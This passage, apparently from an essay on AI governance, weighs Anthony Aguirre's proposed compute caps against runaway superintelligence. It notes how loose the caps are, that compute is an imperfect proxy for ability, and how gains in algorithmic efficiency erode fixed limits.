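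These caps are very loose for most of the harms discussed so far. The rate cap equals the stated speed of about 100,000 H100s, whereas eight are enough to run a trillion-weight model. Aguirre accepts that some powerful and dangerous systems would remain possible. His main target is a runaway to superintelligence, which he expects to need far more compute. Even for that purpose, he describes compute as a very imperfect proxy for ability and expects the caps to become harder to maintain as hardware gets cheaper. The caps may also have to be lowered as algorithms improve. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, a developer who stayed within 10^27 FLOP could achieve two years from now what would take 3.6 × 10^28 FLOP today.
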